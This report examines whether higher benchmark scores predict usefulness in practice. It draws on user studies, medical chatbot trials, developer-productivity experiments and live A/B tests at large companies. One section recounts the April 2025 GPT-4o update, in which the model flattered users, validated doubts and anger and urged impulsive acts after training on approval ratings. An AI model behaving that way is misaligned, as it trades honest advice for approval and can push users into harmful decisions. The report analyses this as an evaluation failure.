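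This is a clear agreement, but the engines' average precision differed fourfold. Al-Maskari and colleagues also looked at the 14 topics where the two engines were closest in relative terms, with scores of 0.11 and 0.14. On those topics, people saved 2.32 and 2.50 relevant documents, and the difference was not significant. They point out that the engines in Turpin and Hersh's experiment differed by about as much, and suggest that many earlier studies found no effect because people's behaviour varies enough to hide a small one.

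On the same 14 topics, people took longer to find the first relevant document with the better engine (1.83 minutes) than with the other one (1.37 minutes). The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper compares so many subgroups and measures that a few results in the wrong direction are likely by chance.

The application metric in this experiment is also close to the benchmark metric. The main count includes only documents the official assessors had judged relevant, and average precision uses the same judgments. When Al-Maskari and colleagues counted everything people saved as relevant, the better engine still led by 5.31 documents to 3.96, but the difference was no longer significant in the sets of 14 topics. The share of relevant documents in the top 200 results was also a better predictor of the number of relevant documents saved than average precision was, with a correlation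 of 0.62 compared with 0.42.

### Why doctors with a better engine gave the same answers

Van der Vegt, Zuccon and Koopman (2020), in *Do better search engines really equate to better clinical decisions?*, measured decisions rather than saved documents, which are rarely the purpose of a search. They gave 16 clinical questions to 109 people, of whom 85 were final-year medical students and the rest doctors and nurses. One question was whether a drug called tamsulosin makes a kidney stone more likely to pass. Participants first answered from memory, then searched the medical literature and answered again. The software switched between a standard search engine and a state-of-the-art one whose MAP was 73% higher.

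| | Standard engine | State-of-the-art engine |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.111 | 0.193 |
| Right answers before searching | 35% | 33% |
| Right answers after searching | 53% | 54% |
| Time per question | 260 seconds | 253 seconds |

Searching helped a great deal, but which engine people used made no significant difference to accuracy or time. If we treat all the answers as independent, the margin of error for the difference in right answers after searching runs from about 4 points in favour of the standard engine to 6 points in favour of the other. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from the other engine, but not one of two or three points, which could still matter to a hospital.

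The better engine may have helped people in a hurry. Among those with only three minutes per question, 16% of answers changed from right to wrong after a search with the standard engine, compared with 10% for the better one. This was the only significant difference among many that van der Vegt and colleagues tested, so the result needs replicating.

An engine's benchmark advantage can shrink in use because users may ask about different topics from those in the test collection, write different queries, or misread or ignore what they find. On the test collection, the better engine led by at least 33% on every metric. When van der Vegt and colleagues scored both engines on the participants' own queries, the lead was only 9%. They estimated relevance for this calculation from the documents that had led participants to correct a wrong answer, a method that may understate the difference.

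People lost the rest of the advantage when they read the documents. About half their answers were still wrong after the search, and van der Vegt and colleagues found that the ability to interpret documents correctly mattered much more to success than the quality of the search engine. A team in this position would probably gain more from summarizing the evidence more clearly than from improving the ranking again.

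### Medical advice from chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people make medical decisions, in an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had considered.

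Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the second group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also tested the models alone by giving them the full scenarios.

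| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

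On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. These participants were significantly less likely than the controls to name a relevant condition. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the controls.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the participant's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in nearly the same words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person received advice to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

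When a model suggested a relevant condition, people often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

Unlike the headline figures, the table also shows whether a better model led to better decisions. GPT-4o alone chose the right course of action about 16 points more often than Llama 3, but the published test statistics imply that their users were within about 3 points of each other, so little if any of this advantage carried over to users. Llama 3 alone was better than GPT-4o at naming conditions, while GPT-4o's users did slightly better than Llama 3's, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a reversal. Command R+ was last on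 both measures, even though it mentioned a relevant condition in more conversations than the others.

Standard benchmark scores were also a poor guide to how participants would do. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results across models and scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, more often than the real participants did, and their scores on each scenario did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

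Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. A model that asks better questions could fix much of the problem. The participants were acting out a scenario for £2.25, and a person who is ill might describe the symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. The solo test gave each model a complete and well-written case, which no patient provides, so part of the gap comes from that extra information rather than from failure to use the advice.

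### When accuracy matters only for accepted advice

Professionals can have the same difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI alone did better than professionals using it. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it. In the other, a language model only marginally improved physicians' diagnoses.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical reason why a more accurate adviser can lead to worse joint decisions. In its model, a person sees a recommendation with a confidence score and either accepts it or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the case alone also loses λ points for the effort, and the person gets it right with probability a.

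Accepting a recommendation that has probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)β on average. Solving the case earns a − (1 − a)β − λ. A rational person therefore accepts only if

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

If a wrong decision loses 1 point, solving a case oneself loses half a point, and the person never makes mistakes, the threshold for accepting the model's advice is 0.75. Below it, the person solves the case themselves, so the model's accuracy on those cases affects neither the decision nor the effort.

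Suppose an office with these costs replaces its model and handles 100 cases. The numbers are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations above the threshold | 60, with 57 right | 40, with 38 right |
| Recommendations below the threshold | 40, with 20 right | 60, with 42 right |
| Accuracy | 77% | 80% |
| Points from accepted recommendations | 54 | 36 |
| Points from cases the person solves | 20 | 30 |
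| Total points | 74 | 66 |

The new model is more accurate, but the person and model together perform worse. The model's improvement is in cases the person still has to solve, and it is confident less often, which adds 20 cases to the person's workload.

Bansal and colleagues tried to exploit this by training models to maximise the whole team's expected points. On a dataset they built for the purpose, accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, but the points actually earned rose from 0.59 to 0.65 per case. They also tested two types of model on each of four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected points rose in six of these eight comparisons, but the points earned from right and wrong decisions fell in all eight, by 0.02 to 0.08 per case.

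The two measures differ because expected points depend on how confident the model is. A right answer with 99% confidence counts for more than one with 80%, but the person accepts both and gets the same benefit. Bansal and colleagues then simplified the datasets so that they could search exhaustively for the best linear model. On new data, this improved the points earned on only two of the four real datasets, by less than 0.01 per case. Their argument is sound, but acting on it brought almost no practical gain on real data. These tests also used a formula in place of real users.

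### Trust after an update

The formula also assumes that the user can rely on the model's stated confidence. Many people instead learn from experience which kinds of cases a system gets wrong, and they check those. An update can make this knowledge outdated even when it raises accuracy.

In another invented example, with the same costs as before, a clerk handles 100 letters, 60 typed and 40 handwritten. The old model gets all 60 typed letters and 20 of the handwritten ones right. The clerk has learned this, and so accepts its output for typed letters and processes the handwritten ones without it. The new model gets 54 typed letters and 34 handwritten ones right.

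| | Old model | New model, old habits | New model, new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Letters the clerk processes alone | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Total points | 80 | 68 | 76 |

The update creates six negative flips, all in typed letters that the clerk no longer checks. If the clerk carries on as before, accuracy rises by 8 points, but six wrong decisions get through and the clerk saves no time. With experience, the clerk learns that the new model handles handwriting well enough to accept all its decisions. That recovers only some of the loss, because the new model's mistakes, unlike the old one's, are not easy to predict. Bansal and colleagues likewise argue that predictable performance can be worth a small sacrifice in accuracy.

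The outcome depends on the penalty for a wrong decision. If it were less than two-thirds of a point, a clerk who had adapted would do better with the new model. A confidence score that reliably identified the new mistakes would also help, since the clerk could check those letters and accept the rest. Telling users what an update has changed takes little effort and could shorten how long they rely on outdated habits.

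### Programmers with and without AI

In the best-known experiment on AI and working time, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI than when they could not, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This is a level gap, since the models of the time had good scores on coding benchmarks. It is not evidence of a reversal, because the experiment did not test whether developers would have been faster with a lower-scoring model.

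The finding is also out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, 10 of the original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
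| Second experiment, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants said in interviews. It also believes the second experiment underestimates the benefit because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

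More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people more selective.

An experiment can underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI would speed up. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so the true saving is 10 hours out of 40, or 25%. If the developer submits the five tasks AI does not speed up but only two of the five it does, the experiment will find a saving of 4 hours out of 28, or 14%.

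Other problems affected the measurements. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, so the same number of hours did not always produce the same result.

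Between the two experiments, the tools improved and their estimated effect on working time changed from a slowdown to a probable speed-up. This is weak evidence that benchmark scores track usefulness, because the pay, the tasks and most of the developers changed too. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI, though such assignments could discourage even more people from taking part.

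An organisation that already uses AI can avoid much of the difficulty of running a controlled experiment by randomly assigning tasks to its current model or the proposed replacement. Nobody then has to work without AI, and the organisation gets the comparison it needs to detect whether a model with better benchmark scores performs worse in use.

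## Evidence from live deployments

A company with many daily users can compare two models while those users do their ordinary work instead of acting out a scenario, and it can record the outcomes it cares about, such as sales or working time. However, many live studies don't report both benchmark scores and live results, which are needed to tell whether the model with the better score performed worse in use.

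### Live tests, before-and-after studies and case reports

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to the current system or a changed one and records what both groups do. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the change. The result applies to the people who took part, the behaviour the software recorded and the days or weeks the test lasted.

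Most changes do not produce the gain their developers hoped for, so a single flat result after a model upgrade is weak evidence against the benchmark. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were designed to improve. It also quotes an estimate that about 10% of Google's roughly 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to business changes.

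A before-and-after study compares an organisation's figures from before and after it introduces a tool. It can use data the organisation already collects, but anything else that changed in the meantime also affects the result. If a clinic starts using a note-writing tool in April, and its patients have simpler complaints in spring than in winter, doctors will finish their notes sooner even if the tool doesn't help.

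Some studies have no comparison. Reiter describes a system that alerts a lender's credit officers to news about corporate borrowers. Of 3,500 alerts, 23% contained new and useful information. A precision of 0.23 would look poor on a benchmark, but the alerts may be worthwhile if an officer can dismiss a useless one in seconds.

A case report is a team's own account of one deployment. It can show that something happened and suggest why, but it can't show how often it happens. Without a comparison group, it also can't reliably separate the model's effect from other factors.

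### Offline gains and business gains at Booking.com

*150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) presents lessons from about 150 models at the travel site Booking.com. One lesson came from comparing offline gains, which the company calculates from stored data before launch, with the results of live randomised trials.

They made 23 comparisons, each between a model that had already proved its value in a trial and a proposed replacement. The offline score was AUC for models that classify and mean reciprocal rank for models that order a list. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the first correct item is in first place, 0.5 if in second place, and so on. The live result was the relative change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who make a booking.

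The correlation between offline and business gains was −0.1, according to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, an article about the paper. With only 23 comparisons, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so the data rule out a strong positive relationship across these comparisons, but not a weak positive or negative one.

Even a correlation of zero would not mean that model quality is irrelevant. If all 23 replacements had increased bookings, but the size of the increase was unrelated to the size of the offline gain, the correlation would be about zero and every upgrade would still have been worth making. For the same reason, the correlation doesn't show how many replacements were reversals.

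The comparison also leaves out the bad models that would make the value of quality most obvious, because every old model had already succeeded in a trial and a team is unlikely to test a replacement it expects to fail. Booking.com found that all its model families had provided business value, and that machine learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects.

Noise in the live results would weaken the measured correlation further. Suppose the true correlation between offline gains and business effects is 0.5, but three-quarters of the variation in the measured business effects is due to chance. The measured correlation would then be 0.25 on average, which is inside the interval.

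Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak relationship. One is saturation, meaning that a product that has been improved for years may have little business value left to gain from a better model.

Another reason is that too few users see any difference between the models. *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Motohashi, 2019), a set of slides explaining the paper, gives an example in which the current model is right 80% of the time. The new model fixes half of the current model's errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the models disagree in only 15% of cases, so the other 85% of users get the same output from both.

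This makes a real benefit hard to detect. Suppose 5% of visitors book with the old model, and the new model raises that to 5.5% among visitors for whom the two models disagree. Across all visitors, the rate rises only from 5% to 5.075%. An ordinary A/B test would need about 1.3 million visitors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company runs both models for every visitor and analyses only the cases where they disagree, it needs about 31,000 such cases per group, or about 210,000 visitors per group before filtering. Booking.com uses this design to compare models.

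A third reason is that teams can over-optimise a proxy. Bernardi and colleagues describe a Booking.com model that learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was looking at. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but ended up with too many similar choices, which hurt bookings. The accounts of the case give no figures.

*OptiCover* (2026) reports a similar problem in choosing cover photos for a booking marketplace. The developers used a model trained on clicks from the home page to choose photos for the search page, and concluded that more clicks there do not necessarily mean more bookings. Results improved when they first limited the choice to photos that suited the guest's search. The system works with images, but a team that trains a text recommender on clicks faces the same risk.

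Bernardi and colleagues also suggest that very accurate predictions can unsettle customers.

A better model can also do harm simply because it is slower. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site, increasing response time by about 30% reduced the share of visitors who booked by about 0.5%. A model that improves bookings by 0.3% but slows the site that much would lose the company money, and the loss would not show up in the model's AUC. To separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the model's output, Booking.com can add a third group of users who see the old output without the system running the new model.

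### Live purchases at Amazon

Offline scores did much better in a study of Amazon's product search. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models on the number of items shoppers bought. The study used interleaving, in which a shopper sees one list that merges both models' results. This detects smaller differences than an ordinary A/B test because the same person chooses between the two models' results.

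They then calculated 36 offline metrics on about two million replayed queries and checked whether the model with higher sales also did better on each metric. The difference in sales was statistically significant in 101 of the pairs. The table shows three of the metrics, with counts of wrong choices calculated from the published percentages.

| Offline metric | Agreement with sales | Pairs in which it preferred the model that sold less |
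|---|---|---|
| nDCG of the top 10, based on purchases | 97.0% | 3 of 101 |
| nDCG of the top 10, based on purchase probability (linear gain) | 77.2% | 23 of 101 |
| Average purchase probability of the top 20 | 66.3% | 34 of 101 |

In each pair in the last column, a team that followed the metric would have raised its offline score but sold less. These reversals were measured on real shoppers, and their number depends heavily on the metric. Purchase probability is the number of times people bought a product divided by the number of times they saw it, corrected for its position in the list. A product that few people have seen can have a high purchase probability but contribute few sales, which may be why metrics based on purchase probability agreed less often with total sales.

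The metrics based on purchase probability were also slightly better at detecting differences between models, with statistically significant results for about 98% to 99% of all pairs. A metric can therefore show a statistically significant difference between two models and still rank the wrong one higher.

The 97% figure probably overstates how well an ordinary benchmark would do. Amazon built its best offline metrics from its own customers' purchases and replayed their queries soon after they were made. A legal office that uses a public test set has no data that close to its own work. The 97% figure also measures only how often the metric identified the better model, while the Booking.com correlation concerns the size of the gain. An offline metric can usually identify the better model and still be a poor guide to how much better it will be. Amazon's models also all did the same job, while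 Booking.com combined results from many products.

Other companies have found less agreement between offline and live results. *Predictive Model Performance*, by Yi, Chen and colleagues, reports that the two often differed substantially for advertising models at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It singles out AUC and another score that summarise performance over the model's whole range, including conditions the live system may never encounter. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) accepts that scores such as nDCG can predict business value, but advises companies to check this in each case.

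### A new model for GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, suggests edits while a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, describes live tests of a model that can complete code at the cursor and also propose edits elsewhere. The model replaced two others, one for completions and one for other edits.

On a benchmark where models restore missing pieces of code, the new model scored higher than the old editing model on all three tests. On gaps of several lines, for example, it scored 82.3%, compared with 75.9% for the old model. The team then ran two live tests against the old pair. The first changed only the model, while the second also changed how the editor handles suggestions, for instance by not showing an ignored suggestion again in another form.

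| Change per user, with 95% margin | New model only | New model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% (±7.5) | +4.4% (±7.4) |
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% (±12.2) | −10.1% (±9.9) |
| Accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds | −13.3% (±7.5) | −3.3% (±5.7) |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% (±1.6) | −11.0% (±1.1) |

In the live test, the new model on its own was faster, but programmers kept less of the code it suggested and dismissed more suggestions. The benchmark compared the new model with the old editing model alone, while programmers in the live control group had both the old editing model and the specialised completion model. Because these baselines differ, the team would need to score the control group's two models together on the same benchmark to establish that the result reversed in live use.

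The team reports 12 metrics for each test. If the metrics were independent and the change had no effect, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level. A standard correction divides that threshold by 12. The fall in retained characters in the first test is still significant at the stricter threshold, but neither change in dismissals is.

The editor strongly influenced these results. In a separate comparison, hiding suggestions that the programmer had already ignored cut dismissals by 22.4% (±8.9 points). Both groups used the same model, so model scores would not have shown this improvement.

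Retained characters are a proxy too. The total can rise because suggestions are longer, and it does not measure whether the code works or how long the programmer took to check it. The team therefore also uses guardrail metrics, which must not worsen beyond a set limit, and has people test the model internally before release. In an earlier phase, these testers found that the model was putting correct code in the wrong place, a fault that neither the benchmarks nor the live tests had detected.

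### Translation, deliveries and clinical notes

Some live tests have found clear benefits. Reiter describes a trial by Russell and Gillespie (2016) on an online shop that translated its customer reviews. Each of the 88,106 visitors who needed translations was randomly assigned either a general translation system or one customised for the site. Visitors with the customised system looked at more pages and were more likely to put items in their carts, and the share who bought something was 8.7% higher. All three differences were statistically significant.

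The trial shows that better-adapted language technology can increase sales. Researchers could also use it to test a benchmark, but only if they scored both systems' translations of the same reviews.

Maheshwary, Paul and Sohoney (2024) reported both offline and live results for a system that learns the map locations of delivery addresses. As Reiter recounts, they first found significant improvements in offline simulations. In a live A/B test covering a few hundred thousand shipments, delivery precision improved by 14.68% and delivery defects fell by 8.79%. The offline and live results agree, although the description of the live test is too short for readers to check how the researchers measured the gains.

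Moramarco's 2024 impact study of software-drafted consultation notes found smaller benefits. Over seven months, 20 clinicians corrected drafts 9% faster than they had previously written notes from scratch. In a comparison of 20 notes of each kind, the corrected drafts had slightly fewer mistakes, but 40 notes are too few to establish a small difference in quality.

If a doctor writes 20 notes a day at 5 minutes each, a saving of 9% is 9 minutes a day. Reiter suggests that the tool may not have been worth its cost. Nine minutes might let a doctor go home earlier but not see another patient, so the clinic might have no additional income to pay for the software. The same clinicians took part before and after, so differences between doctors don't explain the saving, but changes in their patients or working conditions could account for some of it. Because the study covered only one system, it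 doesn't show whether a tool with a better summary score would save more time.

Personalising a text can fail to make it more effective. Reiter and colleagues built STOP, a system that wrote letters to smokers based on their answers to a questionnaire. They randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a personalised letter, a standard letter or a note thanking them for taking part. Six months later they asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with saliva tests. The standard letter had the highest quit rate, though the differences were not statistically significant. A benchmark that scored letters on how well they matched the reader's circumstances would have ranked the personalised letters highest, even though they had no detectable advantage in helping people quit.

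### When live metrics point the wrong way

A live metric can itself be a poor proxy. In one Bing experiment, a bug made the search engine show very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they needed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more relevant relative to the search results.

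Queries and revenue were among the company's main long-term goals, so a team that judged the experiment by them would have kept the fault. Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so it can't measure whether a change attracts new ones. That leaves the other two parts, which can move in opposite directions. These invented figures show how a search engine could gain queries at first and lose them later:

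| Per user, per month | Good results | Poor results, first month | Poor results, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Total queries | 10.0 | 11.3 | 9.2 |

A month-long test would record a 13% increase in queries and only a small fall in sessions. Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the key metric because satisfied people come back more often. A fall in queries per session is a good sign only if people are still completing their tasks, since someone who gives up also makes fewer queries.

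The Bing experiment measured only the short-term gain, so the long-term loss is an inference. Kohavi and colleagues compare the fault to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to competitors. Such a loss is very plausible for a search engine with a strong rival.

Revenue can also rise because of a real improvement. Kohavi's later book with the same main title, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for the titles of Bing's advertisements that raised revenue so much that an automatic alert warned of a probable error. The 12% gain was real and worth over $100 million a year in the US alone. The layout did not significantly hurt the main measures of user experience, and Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period. Revenue rose in both cases, so Bing needed the other measures to tell them apart.

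A metric can also rise because more events are recorded, even if users' behavior stays the same. In another experiment, Microsoft added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. This slowed the site slightly, yet recorded clicks rose. Websites normally lose some clicks because the browser opens the next page before it has finished reporting the click. A delay gives the browser more time to report it, which can raise the count.

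### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model passed its checks. The offline evaluations, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for usefulness, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for it. OpenAI weighed the favourable numbers against the testers' impressions and released the model.

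Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also measured these ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. The tests therefore shared a bias with the training, and a model that learned to win approval by flattering users would also score better in them. Manning had identified the same problem with optimising for F1.

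The timing of feedback probably mattered too. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may rate an answer highly because it calls their risky plan brilliant, then regret the plan weeks after the rating was recorded.

OpenAI published no scores for the two versions and no measurements of harm to users, so the case does not meet the standard for a reversal. It is good evidence of a narrower problem, because OpenAI's offline evaluations and live tests both supported a release that the company, which also had expert reviewers, soon judged to be a mistake. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

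### A news classifier whose users wanted its errors

In a smaller deployment than OpenAI's, users valued something the developers had counted as a fault. Counterdata Network's *Beyond Accuracy*, which Northeastern University published in February 2026, describes a classifier for Pregnancy Justice, a US legal advocacy organisation. The organisation tracks cases in which prosecutors charge pregnant people with crimes related to pregnancy, pregnancy loss or birth. Since November 2024 the classifier has sent the organisation's researchers news articles that may be about such cases, and the researchers mark each one as relevant or not.

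About 40% of the articles they received were irrelevant, which means the model's precision was about 60%. That can be far better than chance. If only 5% of the candidate articles were relevant, a random selection would have a precision of 5%. But the developers were alarmed and thought the model seemed barely better than chance.

They first retrained the model on articles the researchers had marked. The model used TF-IDF, a simple method that gives more weight to words that are frequent in an article but rare in the whole collection. Retraining reduced the false positive rate from 55% to about 10%, largely because the new data contained words such as "midwives" that were missing from the original training set. The 40% figure is the share of articles sent to the researchers that were irrelevant, which is different from a false positive rate.

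The developers then tried larger models that represent the meaning of a text and do not simply count words.

| Model | False positive rate | Computing time, relative to TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, retrained | 0.12 | 1 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.09 | 18 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.07 | 31 |
| MPNet | 0.07 | 105 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 0.23 | 353 |

MPNet reduced the false positive rate by 5 points but took 105 times as long as the simple model. Universal Sentence Encoder reached the same rate, to two decimal places, in less than a third of MPNet's time. The slowest model had the highest false positive rate. After discussing the results with Pregnancy Justice, the developers decided that the small gain did not justify the additional computing and its environmental impact.

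That decision depends on the absolute cost, which may have been tiny. The developers estimated the carbon dioxide emissions at under 1 milligram for TF-IDF and over 10 milligrams for MPNet. A car that emits 120 grams per kilometre produces 10 milligrams in about 8 centimetres. Even 105 times a very small cost can be worth less than a few minutes of a researcher's time. The table also omits recall, so the organisation can't use it to judge whether the larger models found more of the relevant cases.

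Finally, the developers considered raising the operating threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.8. They confirmed in tests that this would remove false positives but also lose some relevant articles. When they presented the choice to Pregnancy Justice, the team said it wanted to keep the false positives. The researchers had marked articles about related policies and criminal cases as irrelevant, but these articles helped them understand the wider context.

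A stricter threshold could therefore have improved precision while making the service less useful to its users. The team's preference is strong evidence that the relevance labels omitted something it valued, but the case report does not measure how long the additional articles took to read or what the researchers achieved with them. An organisation that only needed to count prosecutions might have preferred the stricter threshold, provided that few relevant cases were lost.

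## How often researchers measure effects on applications

Published tests of live language systems, like those at Amazon and Booking.com, are rare. Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, to find out how rare they are. He counted only papers that gave quantitative data on the impact of a deployed system.

### Reiter's search of the archive

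Reiter began with the 122 papers in the Industry Track of EMNLP 2024, a large NLP conference. The track is for real-world applications, so impact data should be more common there than elsewhere. Reiter read every abstract, and the full paper wherever the abstract suggested an impact evaluation. Ten papers (8%) gave impact data.

Reiter also used those ten papers to find keywords for searching the rest of the archive. The best two were "A/B test" and "deployed", but only six of the ten papers had either in the title or abstract. He added terms for clinical trials and before-and-after studies, then searched all 105,850 papers in the archive as of March 2025. The search returned 537 papers, of which 41 contained impact data. The four conference papers that the keywords had missed bring the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

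The keyword search found 41 impact papers, which is a minimum because it must have missed others too. If it finds 60% of impact papers everywhere, the total is about 68, or 0.065%. Reiter's best estimate is higher, at 0.1%, or about 106 papers, with a likely range of 0.05% to 0.2%.

The 0.1% figure is a reasonable judgement, not the result of a formula. The keywords found six of ten impact papers, a sample so small that the true detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. That would put the true share of impact papers between about 0.04% and 0.15%. Reiter also picked the two main keywords because they worked best on those ten papers, so they probably work less well on others.

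| Type of study | Papers found | Described in moderate detail |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 37 | 10 |
| Observation without a comparison | 6 | 3 |
| Clinical trial | 1 | 1 |
| Before-and-after study | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 14 |

"Moderate detail" meant at least half a page on the impact study and at least one table or figure. Two-thirds of the papers did not meet even this low standard. Industry tracks published 32 of the 45 papers, and journals published none. Most of the 14 more detailed studies concern online shops, advertising or customer service, where a company can cheaply test a change on thousands of visitors. These studies are weak evidence about work such as deciding benefit claims.

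The 0.1% estimate also covers the whole archive, and impact studies seem to have become more common over time. Of the 14 detailed studies, 11 date from 2020 or later. At EMNLP 2024 as a whole, Reiter knew of 11 impact papers among about 3,000, or 0.37%.

Reiter does not think every paper needs an impact study. Papers on theory, basic modelling or cognitive science have no deployed system to measure, and neither do position papers or reports of unfinished work. But he expects impact studies in at least some of the papers that propose a system for real use. Nobody has counted those papers separately, but if they made up only a tenth of the archive, 106 impact studies would be 1% of them.

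### Medicine and education

Reiter left out medical journals because the survey was about the habits of NLP researchers. Medicine has a much stronger tradition of trials. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found 73 randomised trials of generative AI for medical purposes, published between 2022 and early April 2026, with 24,150 participants in total. They note that a review in late 2024 had found only five published trials of language models in health care.

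Some of the 73 trials would not meet Reiter's definition because they used written scenarios instead of real patients. The trials' results are also hard to compare with benchmark scores, because this requires knowing exactly which version of a model each trial used, and only 17 of the 74 reports on these trials gave full version information.

*Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter search, which found only four studies of language models in live clinical work up to April 2025. The results were mostly favourable, with lighter workloads and more satisfied users.

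Developers of medical systems that search for evidence before answering still test them mainly on stored data. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of these systems and found that 140 reported only offline evaluation. The other 17 included some evaluation within clinical work, in a prospective study or after deployment.

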